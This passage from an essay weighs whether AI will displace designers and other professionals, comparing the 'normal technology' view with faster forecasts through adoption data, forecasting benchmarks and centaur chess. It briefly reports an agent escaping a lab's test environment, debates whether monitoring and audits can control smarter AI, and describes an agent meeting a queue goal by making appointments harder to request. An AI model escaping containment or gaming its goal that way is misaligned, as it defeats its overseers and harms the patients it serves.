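One reply is that AI may predict what people want better than they can say it. People often describe their own needs badly, which is why usability researchers watch them as well as asking questions. In the 1980s, John Carroll of IBM observed people learning new computer systems and found that they ignored the instructions in the thick manuals they were given and went straight to the task they wanted to do. Part of a designer's job is to understand users better than users can explain themselves, and AI could learn to do the same from much more data.

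Some evidence already suggests that AI is getting better at predicting what people will value. Nielsen describes a study in which Bingyang Ye of Harvard and colleagues had 11 AI models predict which scientific papers other researchers would later cite most. The models had no access to anything published after a cut-off date. Newer and larger models generally did better, as did models given more time to think. Citations are much easier to count than satisfaction with a booking page, so the result may not carry over to design. In November 2026, Nielsen still thought that AI could not simulate research participants. But the defence works only if this weakness is permanent, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it is.

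A better defence separates knowing what someone would choose from having the right to choose it. Suppose an AI can predict with 99% accuracy whether a patient will agree to an operation. The surgeon still has to ask, even though the answer will rarely be a surprise, because the patient's consent gives permission to operate as well as information.

When people want different things, even perfect predictions don't settle what to do. An AI might predict exactly how much each patient would dislike waiting and how much each nurse would dislike working late, but somebody must still decide whose wishes count for more. People may reasonably insist on deciding that themselves.

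The authority to overrule experts doesn't depend on intelligence. A company's owners can overrule engineers who understand its products far better than they do, and they could overrule a superintelligence in the same way as long as it obeyed them. But this authority belongs to patients, owners, voters and regulators, and designers have very little of it. Clients have mostly followed designers' advice because designers knew better what would work. If AI is even better at predicting this, clients can take its advice directly.

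People can also give away their authority. A patient who has accepted fifty suggested appointments may tell the system to stop asking. Others may keep the final say but approve plans they don't understand, which was the difficulty for Conitzer's ants. Nielsen noted in November that people set the goals for AI agents, but the agents heavily influence how those goals are pursued. A hospital may set a goal of shorter queues and find out only later that the AI shortened them by making appointments harder to request.

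### A hospital booking system

Imagine a hospital that wants a new system for booking outpatient appointments. It offers 1,000 appointments a week, and patients miss 80 of them.

With the tools of 2026, AI can interview hundreds of patients by phone and sort their answers. The designer spends two days at the reception desk and notices something that no patient mentioned, which is that the receptionists quietly rebook people who have misread their letters. The managers have asked for fewer missed appointments, but the designer asks what will happen to patients who don't use smartphones. AI then builds several working versions, and the designer tests the best two with real patients. The figures here are invented:

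| | Missed appointments per week | Wait for patients who use the app | Wait for patients who phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 80 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Design A | 30 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Design B | 50 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

Design A meets the managers' original goal better, but patients who phone, many of them elderly, wait longer than they do now. The designer recommends B and has to persuade the hospital's board to accept 20 more missed appointments a week for the sake of fairness. AI agents then write most of the software, while engineers check that it can't lose a patient's records. The designer has contributed a good deal without drawing anything, by noticing what the receptionists do, asking who would lose out and arguing for B.

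With a superintelligence, the hospital might not need any of these contributions. The system could talk to every patient and receptionist, and would probably discover the secret rebooking sooner than the designer did. It would ask who might lose out, knowing that boards regret not asking. It might also find a Design C, with 20 missed appointments and a two-week wait for everybody. Because C would be better than A and B on every measure, nobody would have to weigh fairness against efficiency or need the designer's argument for B.

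Booking a hospital appointment might not involve any screens. A patient's AI agent could arrange it with the hospital's agent and ask the patient only whether Tuesday at ten is all right. Patients who don't want an agent could phone and talk to an AI, or go to the desk if the hospital still has one. Patients would judge the result by whether they got a suitable appointment, and the system could correct itself whenever they didn't.

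C frees 60 appointments a week that patients used to miss, and the board would still have to decide whether to use them to treat more people or to give each patient more time. The superintelligence could predict the effects of either choice, and probably which one the board would make. But the hospital answers to its patients and the public, who may want the choice made by people they can hold responsible.

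The designer is not on the board, but a former designer might be good at running the meetings where patients, nurses and managers argue about those 60 appointments. The people in those meetings might also prefer a person to an AI in that role. However, the hospital would need someone to do this for perhaps a few weeks every few years.

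## The case that change will be slow and people will stay in charge

Unlike the hospital in that example, which installed its superintelligence without any trouble, real hospitals have to test new software, train staff to use it and settle who is liable when it fails. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests, but when hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The sepsis example comes from "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay is the fullest account of a middle-ground future in which AI is far more advanced than today, people still have jobs, and more and more of those jobs consist of controlling AI.

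Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though their term "normal technology" has misled many readers about this. Their later guide to AI as Normal Technology summarizes the view as a claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many chances along the way to influence the result. They decline to say what comes after the future they describe. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers.

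If they are right, AI could pass human level in the laboratory very soon and the designer might still have decades to adapt.

### Four stages

In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to economic change into four stages, with software as the example:

1. **Methods.** Models gain new capabilities, at present very quickly.
2. **Products.** Developers turn those capabilities into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
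3. **Early adoption.** People find out how to use the product well. Programmers first let AI write whole programs from loose instructions, then learned that serious software needs more care.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and industries rearrange themselves around the technology.

Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. His main evidence is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric generator, kept the belts, and gained little. The large gains came when they realised electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, so they could lay out the building around an assembly line. That took 40 years, partly because they also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

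A design studio that gives every designer an AI tool has changed its tools but not how it organises the work. Nobody knows what a studio reorganised around AI would look like. Narayanan speculates that software companies may shrink or vanish because each organisation will make software in-house to fit its own needs. In that case, the hospital would build its own booking system and the studio would lose the contract. Slow change gives designers time, but their jobs may still disappear.

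Some of the delay comes from the need to avoid dangerous mistakes. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only put them on harder roads once they were safe enough on easier ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the cars took so long because AI needs far more examples than a person does, which may not always be the case. This is a good answer about learning but a weaker one about permission. A teenager who learns quickly can take an existing driving test, while the developers of a car that learned in twenty hours would still have to convince a regulator that had never licensed anything like it.

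Narayanan also blames the delay on unreliability. A benchmark score of 70% can mean that an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, which a company can then safely give it. It can also mean that the agent fails at any task 30% of the time without warning, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. His team measured how consistent agents are, how well they cope with small changes, whether they know when they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This helps to explain why companies keep people in the loop. But a better model can fix unreliability, unlike law or habit, and that would remove this part of the delay for everyone at once.

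### How fast people are adopting AI

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users. Hospitals buy sepsis tools through committees, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anybody. The Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI for coding. It argues that people can fit AI into their work this easily because AI resembles a human assistant, unlike the statistical models of the 2010s.

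Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deploying a capability is different from its diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. "AI as Normal Technology" cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their later guide to the essay adds an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

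That last example can be used against their argument. The guide also says that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. A single product release overcame a habit that had held people back for a year. Some obstacles that look like slow human learning may be bad design, which is hopeful for designers, at least in the short run.

Most of these figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how intensively people use AI now. The larger disagreement is about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project names AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face few regulations and know the tools better than anyone, so the usual delays hardly apply to them. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that the project was right about laboratories, but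 it doesn't show that hospitals will adopt AI quickly. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help there too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but that assumes superintelligence has already arrived.

The electricity comparison is weaker for new companies. Old factories had to tear out belts and retrain foremen, but someone building a factory from scratch did not. Likewise, a firm founded in 2027 could have two employees and a thousand AI agents, and sell booking systems to hospitals that have not reorganised anything. Hospitals would still buy slowly, but existing studios would have to keep up with their new competitors, which may mean adapting much faster than they would choose.

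### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the picture of superintelligence as the next species above humans on a scale of intelligence. They doubt that intelligence fits on one scale, and they think AI's effects depend on power, not intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people owe most of theirs to tools and learning rather than to having better brains than their ancestors. They see AI as another of these tools, so they argue that better AI also makes people more capable.

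The AI Futures Project gives much the same reply as Yudkowsky and Soares to the point about scales. It cites a 2017 parody whose reasoning would imply that no one can say a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, disputes the claim about tools. If every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in "people with AI", then people can never fall behind, by definition. Chess illustrates the problem with counting this way. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted contests between human-computer teams and argued that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human had become useless to the team, which meant chess programs had passed the human obsolescence test.

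Narayanan and Kapoor know this story but consider chess unusual, because fast calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage there. The essay offers two counterexamples. The AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins with about 90% accuracy, after older methods had levelled off at about 40%. AI has also begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, and the results of autumn 2026 make this example much stronger than it was when the essay appeared. But answers in both fields can be checked, and Narayanan already expects AI to do best in such fields.

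The distinction between capability and power is a good reason to doubt that a highly intelligent AI must end up in control, since its owners decide what it's allowed to do. But it offers designers less reassurance about their jobs, because an AI doesn't need power of its own to replace them. The hospital can use its power to stop hiring designers. To show that jobs are safe, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the claim that in many kinds of work AI won't be much better than people.

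### Their forecasts about forecasting and persuasion

They made this claim testable. In many fields, they wrote, people already perform close to the "irreducible error", the mistakes that nobody could avoid because the world is partly random. For a fair coin, even a superintelligence can't improve on a forecast of 50%. They predicted that this limit would keep AI from meaningfully outperforming trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

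The AI Futures Project agreed that there must be a limit but saw no reason to place it at the human level. It argued that someone making the same prediction in 1980 would have set the limit at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", amateurs with unusually good records, and then found ways to combine forecasts that did even better.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and giving 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model on its benchmark, ForecastBench, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July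 2026, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though not clearly better.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving machines are being compared with a fixed human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. Live tournaments avoid this problem. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) covers contests on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. A negative score means that the professionals won.

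| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew a judgment from the year before that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville has been working with a company that makes forecasting AI.

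So the prediction about forecasting has not failed yet, because AI has matched people but not meaningfully outperformed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* went too far in calling it a baseless claim that events were already falsifying. The essay did not expect parity until mid-2027, though, and progress was faster than that. Parity alone doesn't show whether people are close to the limit. If they are, AI should now level off near their scores; otherwise, it should pull ahead within a year or two.

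Some independent evidence suggests a limit to forecasting accuracy. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August. Public information may offer little more that would improve forecasts. Or markets may be very good at pooling what many people know, and a much better forecaster could still beat them.

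Even if irreducible error keeps AI from forecasting better than people, forecasters may lose their work to an AI that only matches them. Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and has argued against Narayanan and Kapoor, but the point about cost doesn't depend on that. An AI that is exactly as good, and much cheaper and faster, will get most of the commissions. Nobody yet knows how well AI does on less standard questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, so people may keep those for a while.

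The evidence on persuasion is weaker on both sides. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is very different from getting them to act against their own interests. The essay also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These grave cases are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but they don't show whether a trained human manipulator would have been less effective. An experiment to find out would be unethical, so the prediction may stay untested.

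### Steering the ship

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan splits software work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and being accountable for the result. AI speeds up the building, which was only about a third of the work. Even if coding took no time, an engineer would get at most one and a half times as much done. The other two layers may grow, because faster coding means more projects to choose between and more results to check.

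He expects the same in other professions and compares it to the change from rowing boats to ships. Rowers both powered and steered their boats. Once engines supplied the power, steering and navigation became specialised jobs, and a modern ship may have dozens of them. AI is best at tasks with checkable answers, so he thinks human effort will move to deciding what a good result would be and evaluating whether the AI has produced one. METR asked models for new tests and got none that were useful, which supports his view for now.

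This is very nearly the designer's plan, and Narayanan supports it with employment figures. Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are more of them today. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, even though AI translation nearly matched theirs almost ten years ago. Cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, and the new branches needed tellers. In each case, lower costs increased demand for the service.

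In these cases people kept some part of the job that the machine couldn't do. If AI also took over half of the deciding and delivering, each engineer could do three times as much, and demand would have to triple to keep everyone employed. If AI took over all of that work, no increase in demand would save their jobs. The figures are good evidence about partial automation, which most designers will face over the next few years, but not about what would happen if premise 4 came true.

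There is also some doubt about how much control people would keep. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who accepts every decision the AI suggests is in charge mainly in name. In the keynote, Narayanan warns against using agents as black boxes and against giving AI tasks that users have never learned to do themselves. He also thinks a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI behaved well, and he wants laws to prevent it. The guide to AI as Normal Technology calls the view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so Narayanan and Kapoor are campaigning for people to stay in charge as well as predicting it. It is unclear whether competition would let such an arrangement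 last.

They think companies can control AI with audits, monitoring and the ordinary security rule of giving each program only the access it needs, without first making sure that the AI shares human values. According to the guide, this doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project accepts such methods for systems near human level but expects them to fail against much smarter ones. The agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 counts somewhat against the more optimistic view, even though OpenAI managed to shut it down.

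Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project compares this to early 2020, when some people dismissed a pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as fast outside China. It also argues for preparing even if the danger is 50 years off, since people often wish an earlier generation had started preparing for climate change.

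### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor. At a workshop, they had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Most of the agreement between the two camps depends on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. That is a much higher standard than matching the median human. Until strong AGI arrives, both camps expect AI to spread gradually, like a normal technology, and think people who lose one task to it will probably be able to move to another. Both agree that the world won't be normal at all if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade.

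Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this will happen, because they believe nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory. It would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which would limit its speed. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035.

The camps also agreed that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks but might still fail at simple errands in 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems or make important decisions in government, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. These points may matter more for policy than the dispute about dates.

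All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in October 2026 an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. The *AI 2027* side has since moved its forecasts forward by years. Narayanan has changed his view much less. In July 2026 he still held that his framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and the guide to AI as Normal Technology concedes that he and Kapoor are more likely to be wrong if that happens.

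But he doesn't think self-improvement would end jobs by itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* separates four things that people often conflate: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies the others. A system might make itself faster and cheaper without becoming more creative, which is harder to measure. He also thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if nobody released a better one. These distinctions are a useful correction for anyone who assumes that a lab's announcement tells us when mass unemployment will arrive. They are less reassuring about the longer term, because AI that had taken over the work of improving AI would presumably also be used to improve reliability and overcome the other obstacles he lists.

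### Smarter machines in an unchanged world

Noah Smith, who argued that scarce compute could protect wages, wrote on his blog Noahpinion in 2026 that people have invented machines smarter than themselves. He said that AGI or superintelligence, "or whatever you want to call it", is certainly here. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. Yet people still commute, sit at computers and get paid, productivity is growing decently but not amazingly, and America has slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than it did ten years ago.

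This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities could advance quickly while daily life changed slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, likewise found in May that their view seemed to fit much of the evidence, including average economic growth and rising pay for radiologists. But their opponents also expected the world to look much the same at this point, so the slow change so far doesn't favour either side. In the joint essay in Asterisk, both camps predicted that most people would still have ordinary jobs in early 2029.

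The evidence is also very early and can mislead, just as a count of American horses in 1900 would not have shown their coming decline. Both views expect most of the change to come later, the slow view because organisations have hardly begun to rearrange themselves, and the fast view because AI hasn't fully taken over AI research.

Smith may also be overestimating AI. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, not even a translator's. If he is right, people still have jobs mainly because AI can't yet do them, and there has been little chance to see whether institutions slow its adoption. Hiring in the first occupations that AI can do completely would be a better test of the slow view, just as pay in them would test Restrepo's model. Ten more years of hiring people for those jobs would be strong evidence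 for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while an end to hiring within two years would give the designer reason to worry.

Smith considers another explanation, that intelligence has diminishing returns. Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work makes little difference. Smith gives the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who is superhuman at mathematics but no better than other clever people at choosing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better at that. The same might be true of parts of design, where a brilliant booking page may save patients about as much time as a competent one.

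On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives three reasons to expect large changes even if AI is not much cleverer than people. Companies can add more AI by building data centres, whereas nobody knows how to raise the birth rate. AI could watch every worker and sensor at once and so pick up know-how that no single person has, such as the thousands of small tricks that let the German firm Zeiss make the world's best mirrors. It might also find regularities too complicated for any human to grasp, which Smith calls "cloud laws". Language models similarly learned to write without anyone discovering simple rules for language.

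The second reason is a problem for the slow view in particular. Narayanan lists unwritten professional knowledge among the obstacles he says will take decades to clear. If AI can learn it by watching people work, that obstacle may shrink much sooner. A studio that records its designers' every decision could then be helping to train the AI that replaces them.

### Where people part ways over jobs

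Both camps can look at the same economy and each feel confirmed. *Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, tries to identify by computer what they disagree about. Its latest version, from September 2026, covers nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which researchers, executives and critics talk about AI for hours at a time.

Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Then they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, including conclusions by people who had never met, and looked for where the two arguments contradicted each other. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled.

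On jobs, 66 conclusions were optimistic and 36 pessimistic. Of the 2,358 pairs by different speakers, only 869 really conflicted. The roots of those conflicts compare with the premises as follows:

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Causal claims | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Facts about the present | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 15.8% | 6.7% |

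Speakers often cite facts and seldom dispute them, but they disagree about whether the past is a guide to the future. Optimists expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as machines always have. Pessimists expect this time to be different, either because the gains will go to a few owners or because AI will replace thinking itself and leave people no other kind of work to move into. Narayanan's examples of cash machines and radiologists fit the optimists' view, and the friend's advice to the designer fits the pessimists' view.

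Values can still matter a great deal in a disagreement between two particular people. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the losses will correct themselves. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average justifies urgent help for the people it hurts.

The method has clear limits. All the speakers were guests on one podcast, which favours people from technology and science, and few of them design screens or drive lorries for a living. The 869 conflicts reuse the same 36 pessimistic conclusions about jobs in different pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 869 independent conflicts would, though the researchers allowed for this in their margins of error. The speakers might also have settled some of these conflicts quickly if they had talked to each other. The models had to fill in at least one unstated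 premise for about three-quarters of all the conclusions. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but nobody checked in the same way whether the models had identified and classified the disagreements correctly.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute the low figure for facts. Their guide to AI as Normal Technology calls the debate about the speed of diffusion "surreal" because the two sides can't agree on what is happening now. For example, the AI Futures Project's study puts the share of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions at 76%, while the American Medical Association found that about 12% used a chatbot for second opinions. Podcast guests rarely go into that much detail, so the low figure may leave out factual disagreements that only appear when people compare their numbers. Those would be the easiest to settle, since someone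 could count how many hours designers spend on work that AI could already do, and count again a year later.

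## Whether a middle-ground future could last

A middle-ground future could arrive and then disappear. Horses and tractors shared American farms for decades before tractors replaced the horses. Someone who said in 1930 that the two could coexist was right, but it would have been a mistake to go into horse breeding for that reason. Similarly, counting designers' hours each year would show how fast AI is taking over their work, but not how much of it designers will eventually keep.

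Whether the world passes through a middle state is a separate question from whether it stays there. For a designer planning ten years ahead, a middle state that lasts forty years is as good as a permanent one, while one that lasts three years leaves little time to do anything but prepare for the next change.

### Dickens's two futures

Michael Dickens, who told animal charities that AI training would soon be irrelevant, thinks only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows, either because it reaches a natural limit or because people choose to stop until they know how to make AI safe. In the other, superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds, self-replicating space probes and machines that build things molecule by molecule.

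He borrows an illustration from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in which someone in England experiences the five centuries from 1520 to 2020 as five years while everyone else lives at normal speed. In the fourth year, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March and the telephone in July. Each of those months is a kind of middle state, but each is too short to build a career in.

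Dickens forecasts close to 100% unemployment even if AI stops at the 99th percentile of human ability, but this depends on what the percentile measures. Fewer than one person in a hundred can design a bridge, so an AI at the 99th percentile of bridge design couldn't design one either, and engineers would keep their jobs. Dickens more likely means an AI with a mind like a very able person's. It could learn to design bridges in a few years, and a company could then copy it a million times. That would threaten nearly every office job, though the wage models suggest people might end up with very low pay rather than no work.

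In the comments, titotal objected that this future isn't especially weird, because it just assumes that superintelligence will soon build every technology anyone has proposed. Someone in 1965 might have been baffled by a future in which very powerful computers fit in a pocket but no human has travelled beyond the Moon. Practical and logistical obstacles are very hard to foresee, so a list of coming inventions is a confident forecast, even if it sounds wild.

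This is a good objection to the list, but it gives little support to a middle-ground future, because that is also a forecast. Dickens makes the same point about people who assume that laws and institutions will stay as they are. He accepts that someone might reasonably find AI too unpredictable to plan around, but he objects to predicting revolutionary technology in an otherwise unchanged society.

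Another commenter, Hodz, described a middle state in more detail. Progress might slow while AI's abilities were still uneven, so that AI replaced every programmer but not investigative journalists or people who do lab experiments. Dickens replied that this is virtually impossible, because programming and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI research. An AI that had mastered them would soon help build one that could do the other jobs. The acceleration at Anthropic partly supports him, but a roughly tenfold increase in research work there has only about doubled the pace of progress, so Hodz's middle state may well be unstable and still last for years.

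Hodz also pointed out that Dickens's first future covers many outcomes, including some in which AI transforms the economy without becoming fully general. It also includes a world that deliberately stops AI between its present level and superintelligence, which could be a middle-ground future. So Dickens is better read as claiming that a middle-ground future won't last unless something holds AI back. Whether that is right depends on how strong the pressures against such a future are.

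### When human help costs more than it adds

Competition is the main pressure on a middle-ground future. Suppose a studio uses AI to design booking systems and pays a designer $2,000 to check each one. The AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of projects, each mistake costs $100,000 to fix, and the designer catches half of them. On average the designer saves $5,000 per project, so the studio gains by paying for the check.

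Now suppose that a better model makes serious mistakes in only 2% of projects. The designer still catches half of them, but that now saves only $1,000 per project, and a rival without a designer can charge less. If the designer also spoils one good design in fifty, at the same cost of $100,000 each, those errors cost the studio about $2,000 per project. The studio would then do better without the designer even if the designer worked for free.

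Designers could be replaced even if nobody wants them gone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, possibly until they can't compete at all. They also describe how the expectation of automation can speed it up, as firms and students stop investing in the skills for jobs they think AI will soon do. If enough design students took the friend's advice, studios would find fewer good designers to hire and would have more reason to automate.

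Competition is weaker in some places. A public hospital with no rival nearby can employ a designer it doesn't need without having to close, and some customers will pay extra for human work. But the hospital still has a budget, and someone will eventually ask whether it should keep paying the designer.

### Human-computer chess teams

Chess provides the best record of how long people can keep improving on a machine that already beats them. When Kasparov's contests in which players used computers began in 1998, the gap between people and machines was still small. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls tying two serious matches in 2003 against programs running on commercially available machines.

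Eight "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, programs and teams of both, which players call centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently finished first, although the programs were by then stronger than any human. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a post on chess.com, says that two amateurs with three ordinary computers won in 2005 because they knew when to trust their machines and when to overrule them.

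It is harder to say when this stopped. The chess.com post says the mid-2010s but gives no evidence, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* says about 2013. Correspondence chess, in which players can take days over a move and use any program they like, suggests a later date. Around 2018, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still described opening research as joint work by people and engines (chess programs), though ChessBase was promoting a database of such games at the time.

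*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) is a first-hand account by Jon Edwards, who had just won the world correspondence championship. In one of his earlier wins, the engines of the time favoured a move that kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn endgame. He found one that led to a winning endgame. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move he had prepared before the game began. People and machines had missed it because at first glance it seems to lose a piece.

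Then engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game in the final, he worked out a plan to force his opponent's pawn forward, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. Strong events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards expects accountants, doctors, artists and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade.

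On this evidence, people kept adding something for ten to twenty years after Deep Blue, and for longest where they had the most time to think. But the draws may mean either that people have nothing to add because engines choose better moves, or that engines now play so close to perfectly that nobody could add anything. Krakowski et al. (2023) found a similar pattern in tournament data up to 2017, with draws making up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine-only games. Nobody knows whether design work can also get so close to perfect that nobody could improve it.

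Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated chess teams to study how the human contribution disappears. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between their suggestions. Every team played the same opponent, scoring 1 for a win and ½ for a draw.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
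|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| The pair, managed by a strong chess engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| The pair, managed by a program that had learned only from game results | 0.54 |
| The pair, managed by a program that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The manager that had learned only from results did better than the expert, though it had never been taught chess. Learning when to rely on each partner mattered more than knowledge of the game, which is encouraging for people who hope to direct AI systems without outperforming them.

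Once Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither of the first two managers could get more out of the pair than Leela achieved alone. The manager that could simulate the rest of the game still did better than Leela alone, by using Maia's suggestions sparingly. Maia therefore still had some better moves to offer, but a manager without that foresight couldn't tell which ones they were. No studio can look ahead to see how each design will turn out. A designer might keep having good ideas that the AI lacks and still fail the human obsolescence test, because nobody could tell them from the bad ones.

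Much of the research on working with AI doesn't address this problem. In a review of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two measures that people often confuse. If P is the quality of the work, H is the human and A is the AI, then

$$\text{augmentation} = P(H+A) - P(H), \qquad \text{synergy} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

Suppose a designer scores 60 alone, the AI scores 90, and the two together score 85. Augmentation, the gain over the designer alone, is 25 points, so the designer will truthfully say that the tool helps a lot. Synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, is −5, so the employer would get better work from the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis of many kinds of task, in which people with AI did better on average than people without it, but no better than the stronger partner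 alone. Only seven of the 84 groups of chess studies they reviewed examined synergy.

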